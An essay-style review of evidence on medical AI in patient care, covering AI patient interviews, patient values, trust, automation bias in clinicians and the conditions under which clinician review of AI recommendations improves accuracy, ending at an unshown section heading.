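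An AI that communicates only by text misses a patient's pallor or laboured breathing, but newer systems can see and hear. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) compared one such system, AI co-clinician, with primary care physicians and two other AI systems in 120 simulated video consultations, about 30 for each. Trainee doctors played the patients from scripts and revealed certain facts only if asked. AI co-clinician's treatment plans were nearly as good as the physicians', and it matched them in judging how urgently a patient needed care. Physicians did better overall on the points specific to each case, and AI co-clinician had particular trouble with physical examination.

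AI interviews can also lose information. Sorin and Klang cite a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through fictional medical scenarios. Those who had help from a language model were no better at choosing what to do, partly because some left out relevant details and the models sometimes misunderstood their questions. In a separate study, GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency department notes and omitted clinically relevant information in 47% of the summaries. A clinician who reads only an AI's summary faces similar risks, although neither study tested an AI taking a history from a real patient.

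More trials are appearing, but they may not show whether AI interviews change treatment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), for example, measures how patients rate their preparation, how clinicians rate the AI's work, and how patients later describe the visit.

The objection is therefore partly right, because an AI can now obtain many of the facts that once required a clinician's questions. The argument that contact gives clinicians information is strongest where the missing fact requires an examination, or where the patient is unlikely to volunteer it to software. The evidence for using an AI interview before a clinician's conversation with the patient is much stronger than the evidence for replacing that conversation.

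### What the patient wants from treatment

Even an AI with every relevant fact has to rank outcomes to recommend a treatment. Software that always recommends the drug with the longest average survival puts length of life ahead of energy, independence or freedom from side effects. Patients rank these things differently, and blood tests don't show how, so a recommendation based on perfect predictions can still be wrong for a particular patient. The values argument is that a clinician should therefore discuss the options with the patient before deciding.

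Suppose that doubling the diuretic would cut the woman's chance of going into hospital this month from 20% to 10%, but would keep her close to a toilet every morning. Let H stand for how bad a hospital stay would be for her, and M for how bad a month of such mornings would be. Leaving other effects aside, the higher dose is better for her if:

0.1 × H > M

An AI can estimate the 0.1 from the records of other patients, but H and M depend on her. The higher dose is probably worth it if she dreads hospital and spends her mornings at home, but it may not be if she drives a bus.

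The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall applied this argument to medical AI in *Computer knows best?* (2019). Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. She warned that if a system's value judgements are fixed and hidden, medicine could return to the days when doctors decided what was best for patients without asking them. She called for "value-flexible" AI that could respond to each patient's goals and help doctors discuss them, rather than for doctors to reject such systems.

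The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied the same year in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* He argued that McDougall had failed to distinguish advice from decisions. On this view, a ranking does not override a patient's values if she and her doctor remain free to choose the second option. He also thought McDougall had overlooked how machine learning could make treatment more personal.

Di Nucci's distinction matters, but advice can still influence a decision that is formally free, as it did for the doctor in the British simulations who felt pressure to start insulin.

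McDougall's own solution raises a harder problem for direct involvement, because if an AI can ask patients about their goals and adjust its recommendations, patients may not need a clinician for this. A defender can reply that many patients have no settled ranking of their goals. The woman may never have considered whether she would accept disrupted mornings to avoid hospital, and her first answer may rest on a misunderstanding of what the drug does. A clinician can notice that she hesitates, explain again, and help her work out what she thinks.

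This reply is plausible, but an AI that takes its time might do the same, and a hurried clinician might assume he already knows what the patient wants. The values argument shows that someone should discuss the options with the patient, but it supports a clinician in particular only if clinicians do this better than software or the patient would rather talk to one. The trials of AI interviews described above don't establish whether clinicians do it better, because they did not measure whether patients received the treatment that best matched their priorities.

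### Trust and continuity

The argument for keeping clinicians involved because of their relationship with patients includes two separate claims. One is that patients are healthier when they trust their clinician, because they disclose more and are more likely to follow their treatment. The other is that care from a person is valuable in itself, even if it makes no difference to health.

John Kelley and colleagues tested the claim about health in *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* (2014). They combined 13 randomised trials of attempts to improve the relationship, such as training clinicians to communicate better. The average benefit to patients' health was 0.11 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant. If the results follow a bell curve, the average patient in the intervention group did better than about 54% of the comparison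 group, where 50% would mean no benefit.

These trials compared better relationships with ordinary ones. Patients in both groups had a clinician, so the trials can't show how much patients would lose if they had no relationship with one. That loss could be larger than 0.11.

Research on continuity, which means seeing the same doctor over time, also suggests that contact with the patient is valuable. In *Continuity of care with doctors* (2018), Denis Pereira Gray and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, 18 of which linked greater continuity to lower death rates. However, these studies were observational, and very ill patients may see many doctors because they are ill. The finding is also weak evidence for the value of a single telephone call from a cardiologist the patient has never met.

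In December 2022, 57% of US adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center thought that using AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment would make patients' relationships with their clinicians worse, while 13% thought it would make them better. Patients who have used AI alongside a doctor tend to be more positive. In the Chinese trial, patients who had talked to PreA rated the specialist's attentiveness at 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.36 for those who had not. The patients knew whether they had used PreA, which could have affected their ratings, but the result counts against the idea that AI must make care feel less personal.

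Some researchers have found that AI seems more empathetic than doctors. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues compared physicians' answers to 195 medical questions on a public Reddit forum with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Health professionals judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to be empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' answers.

These ratings came from professionals judging how a written answer came across to them, not from the patients who had asked the questions. ChatGPT also had the advantage of longer answers, averaging 211 words to the physicians' 52, and the physicians were answering strangers they might never hear from again. The result shows that software can write a kind message and that doctors on a forum often don't, but not that a patient would feel understood, reveal more or take her tablets.

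A clinician's replies may also draw out more information from a patient. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) describes a clinician's interview with a simulated patient. When the clinician remarked that the patient could not fight their way out of the numbness, the patient disclosed more than they had in answer to the previous question. But one exchange with a simulated patient cannot show that clinicians do this better than AI.

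The claim that human care is valuable in itself does not depend on any of these measurements. Janhonen and colleagues defend a version of it, arguing that personal and holistic care requires "a person who cares". A frightened patient may want a human being to know that she is frightened and to take responsibility for the decision, even if software would choose the same drug. But some patients would rather answer questions about sex or alcohol on a screen than discuss them with a doctor. If the relationship matters because of what it means to the patient, this is a reason to offer every patient contact with a clinician, but a weak reason to insist on it when a patient doesn't want it.

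### What the call reveals

In the heart-failure example, the cardiologist phones the woman before changing her dose. She tells him that she has been vomiting since yesterday and feels dizzy whenever she stands up. When he asks how she weighs herself, she remembers that she moved the scale from the bathroom tiles onto the bedroom carpet three days ago.

Scales can give false readings on carpet, so some or all of the 2 kg gain may not be real. The patient has also lost water and salt through vomiting, and her dizziness suggests that her blood pressure may already be falling when she stands. Doubling the diuretic would remove more fluid and could injure her kidneys or make her faint.

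The cardiologist leaves the dose alone for now and asks her to weigh herself again on the tiles. He also wants someone to examine her that day, because the call has not ruled out fluid retention. Heart failure can itself cause nausea when fluid builds up around the gut and liver. He suggests she come to the hospital, but she says her husband died there and she wants to stay at home if it is safe. They agree that a nurse will visit within a few hours to check her blood pressure, listen to her lungs and take blood, and that she will go to hospital if the results are worrying.

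Here the call gives the clinician information and some sense of the patient's values, and it probably makes her more willing to go to hospital if she has to. An AI could have provided some of this. A chatbot that asked about vomiting and dizziness would have found the main reasons not to double the dose, and its developers could add a question about the scale. The case for a clinician's call is therefore stronger when the system only collects weights than when it also interviews the patient.

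The call could also add nothing. Suppose the woman's scale has not moved, she has no vomiting or dizziness, and she has already told the system that her ankles are swollen and she needs an extra pillow to breathe at night. Her blood pressure and yesterday's blood tests are normal. Last month she and the cardiologist agreed that she would double her diuretic for three days if exactly this happened. He telephones, hears the same answers, and tells her to take the dose the system recommended. If he was too busy to call until the next morning, she has spent another night short of breath for no benefit.

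In this version, the cardiologist had already discussed the options with her and knew what she wanted, so the new decision repeated one they had made together.

A clinic cannot always tell beforehand which calls will be useful, but it can estimate how often they are. If one call in 20 changes the dose and each takes ten minutes, the clinic spends 200 minutes for every dose it changes. That may be a good use of time if the change prevents a kidney injury, but may not be if it only prevents dry skin. To find the real rate, cardiologists could record the dose they would choose from the AI's report, then call the patient and note whether they change it.

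## Automation bias in clinicians

Automation bias could lead a cardiologist to double the diuretic of a woman with heart failure because the software recommended it, even after she has said on the phone that she is dizzy.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s from research on aviation. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) quotes their definition, which is the use of automated advice "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Because the definition describes how someone reaches a decision, a doctor can show automation bias even when the advice is correct, and can follow wrong advice without showing it.

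### Complacency, anchoring, confirmation bias and justified trust

Automation complacency is one of several habits that can look like automation bias. AHRQ defines it as poor monitoring of an automated system, especially a very reliable one. If the software went months without a mistake, the cardiologist might stop opening the weight charts. That would be complacent even if the software made no errors while he wasn't looking.

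Anchoring is the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. If the cardiologist reads "2 litres of excess fluid" before he examines the woman, his own estimate may be closer to 2 litres than it would have been otherwise. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats anchoring on an AI's output as one aspect of automation bias, but a colleague's guess can also anchor a judgement.

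Confirmation bias starts from the clinician's own belief. A cardiologist who already suspects fluid retention may check the AI's report less carefully because it has the same finding.

A doctor may also follow an AI because it is usually right, which is reasonable. Suppose a doctor and an AI each classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI is right with probability a, the doctor is right with probability d, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the AI is:

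a(1 − d) / [a(1 − d) + d(1 − a)]

If the AI is 96% accurate and the doctor 80%, a doctor who deferred to the AI in every disagreement would be right in about 86% of them. If the AI's accuracy then fell to 50% and nobody told the doctor, deferring would be right in only 20% of disagreements. The doctor behaves the same way in both situations, so to demonstrate automation bias, researchers need to show that a doctor could have found evidence against the AI's answer but did not look for it or gave it too little weight.

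### Commission and omission errors

Automation bias can lead a clinician to act on a wrong AI output (a commission error), such as a recommendation to double the diuretic of a woman who is short of fluid. It can also lead a clinician to fail to act because the AI gave no prompt (an omission error), as when a patient deteriorates without triggering an alert. The distinction blurs when software labels every case. If an AI wrongly labels a heart murmur "normal" and the doctor sends the patient home, the doctor has both acted on a wrong output and missed a disease that the AI didn't flag.

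In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both errors to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks cannot watch all of them closely. If software handles one task and has done it well so far, it makes sense to concentrate on the others. The person then checks the underlying data less often, or looks at the data without taking it in. This saves effort and does no harm as long as the software works. When the software fails, the person may miss evidence on the screen. On this account, complacency and automation bias overlap, because in both, people withdraw attention from the raw data.

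If automation bias results from limited attention, skill alone will not protect experts, because their attention is limited too. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from earlier experiments that experts and novices both show automation bias, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Limited attention would also lead people to make more of these errors when they are busy, but the evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite some experiments in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and others in which it reduced it. Researchers have also observed automation bias in people who had only one task, so the difficulty of checking an output may matter too.

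Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the early evidence in 2012. They proposed counting the cases in which a clinician reaches the right answer, then changes to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. According to Rosbach and colleagues, clinicians in the reviewed studies did this in 6% to 11% of cases. At least five of those studies date from 1999 to 2006, long before doctors could consult language models.

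### A trial with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors with AI training would still follow wrong advice. They recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

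Between June and August 2025, the physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, ordinary reference sources, or both. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered and the other half to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

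Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Those given flawed advice also put the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

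These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. Only half the cases contained an error, so if the two groups did equally well on the others, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the group offered flawed recommendations may never have seen an error.

Wrong advice still misled physicians in the trial after 20 hours of training. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

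The physicians also had no patient to question or examine. The specialists in the PreA chatbot trial had patients, and they did not seem to copy the chatbot's conclusions. But Tao and colleagues planted no errors, so nobody knows whether those specialists would have caught any.

### Whether the source of the error matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A mistake in a referral letter can also cause a wrong diagnosis. On this view, Qazi and colleagues may have shown only that physicians do worse when given wrong information, not that they have a bias specific to automation.

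The trial's design cannot answer this objection. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's entry in a registry of social science experiments, treats a larger gap between the two groups' scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But both groups had advice from ChatGPT, and the trial had no comparison group that received the same errors from a person or worked without advice.

Without a no-advice group, it is also unclear how much harm the wrong advice did. The gap of about 28 points on the flawed cases combines the benefit of correct advice to one group with the harm of wrong advice to the other. If correct advice raised scores 10 points above what physicians would have scored on their own, wrong advice lowered them by 18, but if correct advice accounts for all 28 points, wrong advice did no harm.

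A trial could separate these effects by giving every physician the same cases and randomly assigning each of them to one of five conditions:

- no advice
- correct advice, supposedly from an AI
- the same correct advice, supposedly from a specialist colleague
- wrong advice, supposedly from an AI
- the same wrong advice, supposedly from a specialist colleague

The last group would settle the objection. The advice must be worded identically whether it is attributed to an AI or a colleague, because fluent prose may persuade a reader whoever wrote it. Suppose physicians score 80% without advice. If they score 70% with wrong advice from either source, the harm comes from the wrong information itself. If they score 70% when they believe an AI wrote the advice and 77% when they believe a colleague did, seven of the ten lost points depend on the source.

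The two groups with correct advice would show whether physicians give more weight to an AI's advice, right or wrong. Researchers could also test Mosier and Skitka's definition directly by recording which test results each physician opens, because a physician who reads every result and is still misled has not used the AI's answer as a replacement for searching.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions for rating 50 mammograms. The researchers led the radiologists to believe, falsely, that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly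 when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

This is strong evidence that experience reduces the effect of wrong advice without removing it, as Parasuraman and Manzey would expect. But all of the radiologists thought the advice came from an AI, so the experiment does not show how they would have responded to the same advice from a colleague.

The reason a doctor follows a wrong recommendation doesn't change the harm to the patient, but it matters more for prevention. If doctors trust software too much because it is software, changing how they think about it might help. If wrong information misleads them whatever its source, hospitals have more reason to focus on making the advice accurate.

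### When an AI gets worse

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice an AI becoming unreliable. They recruited 48 German-speaking participants, of whom 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with help from an AI.

The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its labels to be correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

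Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did not follow it blindly, since anyone who did would have scored zero in the last block. But half of the participants also recorded an answer before seeing the AI's label, and the accuracy of those unaided answers did not decline significantly. From the second block onward, participants were less accurate with the AI than without it.

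Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) did so when asked directly about changes. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, and participants' confidence in their own classifications fell by about as much. In the group that judged first, confidence in the unaided answers also fell, although those answers were not significantly worse.

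Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the AI's. That would have been sensible at first, since by the formula above, a doctor who is right 80% of the time should usually defer to an AI that is right 96% of the time. But such a doctor would disagree with the AI on only about two recordings in ten if it were working, and on eight in ten if it were always wrong. Participants who kept track of their disagreements would have had good reason to suspect the AI.

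Judging a case before seeing the AI's label is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes the clinician think the case through, but it did not help here. In the last block, participants who judged first were 52% accurate after seeing the label, about the same as guessing, while those who saw the label first were 65% accurate. By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

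The experiment has several limits. Every participant completed the four blocks in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results. A real system might drift slowly over months or fail only for certain patients, rather than collapse within 40 recordings. The mismatched visual traces might have confused participants in the last block regardless of the AI. However, the group that judged first saw the same traces before the AI's labels and did not do significantly worse, although with only 24 people the researchers could have missed a moderate decline.

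More than a third of the participants were students, but Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience. None of the participants could examine a patient, whereas a doctor in a clinic who doubted the label "normal" could listen again at another point on the chest or ask whether the patient gets breathless on the stairs.

### Helpful and harmful changes of mind

Doctors who change their minds after seeing an AI's answer may be correcting a mistake or making one. Rosbach and colleagues counted both kinds of change. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Pathologists make such estimates because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

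At least two weeks later, the experts made estimates for the same images again, this time with an AI's predictions. The AI was a working system, very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the correct value with the AI. However, one method of DNA sequencing requires a level of at least 25%, and the AI led experts to the wrong side of that threshold more often than it corrected them. Experts switched to the AI's side in 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, and the switch was helpful in 29 cases and harmful in 38.

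The 38 harmful reversals were 7% of all 560 assessments, within the range that Goddard and colleagues had reported. But in many of the 560, the expert could not have made this error, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The risk when a doctor is right and the AI is wrong must therefore be higher than 7%.

Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much the AI's prediction influenced the final figure. Leaving out a constant, the result was roughly:

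final estimate = 0.55 × expert's first estimate + 0.44 × AI's prediction

With a ten-second limit, the weights became 0.50 and 0.48, so the experts relied more on the AI. Harmful reversals occurred in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the limit. The limit seemed to make them more severe, because the resulting estimates missed the correct value by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it.

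Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually improves on either, so giving an AI nearly half of the weight is not necessarily a bias. Suppose the correct value is 30%, the expert first estimates 29%, and the AI predicts 19%. If the expert splits the difference, the new estimate of 24% falls below the threshold and counts as a harmful reversal, though the expert may not have been careless. People also give slightly different answers when they repeat a visual estimate, and no group repeated the task without AI, so chance probably explains some of the reversals in both directions.

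These weights are relevant to the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice. In another study, people moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice, and in a third, general practitioners moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. This suggests that people may give more weight to advice from software than to advice from other people. But the tasks and participants differed between studies, so this is much weaker evidence than a trial in which both sources gave the same advice.

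### When a citation makes a wrong answer look right

Doctors can check an AI's answer against its sources, but the sources may also mislead them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians used CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages behind its answer. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own.

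The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA had given a wrong answer in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, it had agreed with the physician's original answer, so accepting its advice cannot explain the change.

When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, whether the physician kept the correct answer depended heavily on how they judged the cited passages. Physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in the passages kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one passage supported CORA did so in only eight of 23. The same judgement was useful when CORA was right and the physician had been wrong. Physicians adopted the correct answer in 93 of 121 cases when they saw support, and in 17 of 50 when they did not.

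These physicians relied on wrong advice, but they probably did not show automation bias in Mosier and Skitka's sense. They read and rated the evidence, as the researchers had asked, but mistakenly thought that a passage supported an answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source can concern the right disease or drug without containing the specific evidence needed to establish the answer. The physicians' mistake is closer to what Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu describe, in which misleading information causes errors even when the reader is careful.

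The finding about citations rests on only 48 decisions in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to think the passages supported it. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the overall improvement may have come from taking a second look.

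### Rejecting correct advice

A doctor can also make the opposite mistake, a false override, which means rejecting a correct AI output. In the dermatology study, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right in 171 decisions. Physicians did not adopt the correct answer in 61 of them, or 36%.

False overrides were more common in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026). Clinicians classified diseases of the larynx (voice box) before and after seeing the conclusion of an AI that analyses sound. In 240 assessments, the AI was right and the clinician had initially chosen a different category. Clinicians then adopted the AI's category in 94 of these assessments but not in the other 146 (61%).

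The same clinicians also followed wrong advice. In 102 assessments, the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 24 of these the clinician switched to the AI's category. The group's main difficulty was telling good advice from bad, so it would be misleading to call them simply too trusting or too sceptical. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 39% of the time if it was right and 30% if it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

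A low rate of commission errors, in which doctors follow wrong advice, is not enough to show that they use an AI well. A doctor who ignores every recommendation will never make this kind of error, but she will also miss every chance to use the AI's advice to correct her own mistakes. Researchers need to report how often doctors follow advice when it is right as well as when it is wrong.

The pathologists with more years of practice gave less weight to the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this may protect experienced doctors from wrong advice but also lead them to neglect accurate advice. The dermatology study suggests that a lack of visible evidence can also lead doctors to reject correct advice. When CORA was right but its citations did not seem to support its answer, physicians who had initially been wrong did not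 adopt that answer in 33 of 50 cases.

A false override can harm a patient as seriously as a commission error. Suppose the woman with heart failure is retaining fluid, but the cardiologist dismisses the recommendation because a problem with her scale caused the last one. Her lungs may fill with fluid while he waits for another reading. Whether clinicians' review makes decisions more accurate overall depends partly on how often they wrongly override the AI compared with how often they catch its mistakes.

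## When a clinician's review improves on the AI and when it does not

Clinicians who review an AI's recommendations can make better decisions than they would alone but worse decisions than the AI would alone. The value of their review therefore depends partly on whether the alternative is a clinician alone or the AI alone.

### Two standards for a clinician with AI

Suppose cardiologists choose the right diuretic dose for 80% of heart-failure patients, an AI chooses it for 90%, and cardiologists who review the AI's recommendations choose it for 87%. The reviewing cardiologists do seven percentage points better than cardiologists alone, which meets the standard that clinicians with AI should do no worse than clinicians without it. They are still three points below the AI, so they fail a second standard, that clinicians with AI should beat the AI alone.

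Each comparison suits a different decision. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know how its cardiologists would do without it. A hospital that already has the software and is deciding whether a cardiologist must approve each dose needs to know how the AI would do without review. In this invented hospital, cardiologists do better with the AI than without it, but the AI does better when they don't review its doses.

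Researchers call it weak complementarity when a clinician with AI outperforms the clinician alone, and strong complementarity when the pair outperforms either alone. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* cites a review of health care in which weak complementarity was common and strong complementarity rare.

### When review makes decisions more accurate

Three quantities determine whether a clinician's review beats the AI alone. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, d the share of the AI's errors that the clinician corrects, and f the share of the AI's correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides. After the review, the correct decisions are the correct outputs that the clinician left alone plus the errors that the clinician put right:

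accuracy with review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Review helps only if this is greater than a. Subtracting a from both sides gives (1 − a)d > af, or:

d / f > a / (1 − a)

A clinician's review improves on the AI's accuracy only when it corrects more errors than it introduces. An AI that is 90% accurate produces nine correct outputs for each wrong one, so the share of errors the clinician catches must be more than nine times the share of correct outputs they override.

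A clinician's review can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether it corrects more errors than it introduces. Suppose an AI is right for 900 of 1,000 patients. If a clinician corrects 50 of the 100 errors but overrides 2% of the correct outputs, she introduces 18 new errors, and accuracy rises to 93.2%. If she instead overrides 8% of the correct outputs, she introduces 72 new errors, and accuracy falls to 87.8%.

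Now suppose the AI is right for 980 of the 1,000 patients, and the clinician reviews exactly as well as before, correcting half of the errors and overriding only 2% of the correct outputs. She corrects 10 errors but introduces about 20, so accuracy falls from 98% with the AI alone to 97.0%, whereas in the first example her review raised it by more than three points.

The formula does not include the clinician's own accuracy. An excellent diagnostician who makes the same mistakes as the AI adds nothing, so a mediocre one who knows when to distrust it can be more useful. Contact with the patient can raise d. For example, a cardiologist who hears on the phone that a woman has been vomiting can correct an error that reading alone would not have exposed.

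The AI's accuracy can also change. If it dropped from 98% to 50% after a faulty update, a clinician with the same d and f would raise it to 74%, so review can be worth keeping as a safeguard even if it slightly lowers accuracy when the AI is working normally. The safeguard works only if clinicians notice the failure, and most of the doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment did not.

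### Errors of unequal harm

The formula counts every error equally, but some do far more damage than others. Let C be the average harm that a correction prevents and O the average harm that a false override causes. Review then reduces total harm if:

(1 − a) × d × C > a × f × O

With the 98% accurate AI, the clinician makes about two false overrides for every correction. Her review does more good than harm if a correction prevents more than twice as much harm as a false override causes.

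Review could easily be worthwhile for the woman with heart failure, even though it makes the decisions slightly less accurate. It is worthwhile if, for example, a kidney injury from a needless double dose is five times as bad as one more breathless night. Review may not be worthwhile for software that flags bleeding inside the skull, because dismissing a correct flag could be fatal, while accepting a false one means only a second look at the scan.

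To decide which AI recommendations need a clinician's approval, a hospital needs to consider how harmful each kind of mistake would be, as well as how accurate the AI is. It might require review only where mistakes would do the most harm. For example, it could let the software lower a dose by itself but require a clinician to approve any increase.

### Seven studies of clinicians reading images and tracings

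The formula is easy to apply when researchers record the clinician's initial judgement, the AI's advice and the clinician's final decision. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, collected such records from seven studies. They also prove a general theorem with two conditions. One is the inequality above in different notation. The other, which concerns the comparison with the clinician alone, is that the AI must change more of the clinician's answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

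Their counts give the following percentages:

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | AI errors corrected (d) | Correct outputs overridden (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79 | 78 | 88 | 86 | 11 |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 77 | 73 | 80 | 42 | 5 |
| Ulcerative colitis on video | 83 | 80 | 84 | 63 | 10 |
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 66 | 20 |
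| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | 29 | 17 |
| Bleeding on bowel video | 73 | 83 | 78 | 49 | 16 |
| Inflammation on capsule video | 78 | 81 | 80 | 39 | 10 |

Clinicians did better with the AI than without it in all seven studies, but they did better than the AI alone in only three. In those three, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI even without its help.

The radiologists reading knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors, a much higher share than the endoscopists assessing colorectal lesions. But the radiologists also overrode one in five of the AI's correct outputs, compared with one in 18 for the endoscopists. To improve on the AI, the radiologists needed to correct errors at 4.1 times the rate at which they overrode correct outputs, and they reached only 3.3 times. The endoscopists needed 2.7 times and reached 7.6, so their review did improve on the AI.

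Automation bias was a real problem in the four failures, but clinicians lost more accuracy by trusting their own first answers too much. When a radiologist's first answer about a knee was wrong and the AI's was right, the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of 284 cases. In the other three failures, clinicians also kept their own wrong answer more often than they gave it up. Even if clinicians had never abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, they would still have scored below the AI in three of the four. Campagner and his co-authors, who reported these counts, describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes clinicians less willing to correct it, but the counts suggest a different explanation.

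That pattern may partly reflect how the researchers ran the studies. Clinicians always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more reluctant to change it. In five of the seven studies, the researchers simulated the AI, so they chose how often it was right, and the clinicians had no experience of its track record. All seven studies used images or tracings, and the clinicians could not ask the patient anything.

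### What reviews of many studies found

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Pairing helped when people alone had been better than the AI and hurt when the AI alone had been better.

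Most of those systems were older than today's language models, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The pattern was therefore the same, although almost all the studies and technology were different.

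There are some reasons to discount this result. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any single use. The benchmark is also demanding, since choosing the better of two measured scores tends to select one raised by chance. These problems could make the deficit look larger than it is, but correcting for them seems unlikely to turn a clear deficit into a gain.

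In medicine, the most cited review is a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues. According to *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times by the physician Rajiva Gupta, it found that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the human-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians using language models did not consistently outperform the models alone. It also found no overall time saving, although only three studies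 had measured time.

### Why doctors with a strong AI fall short of it

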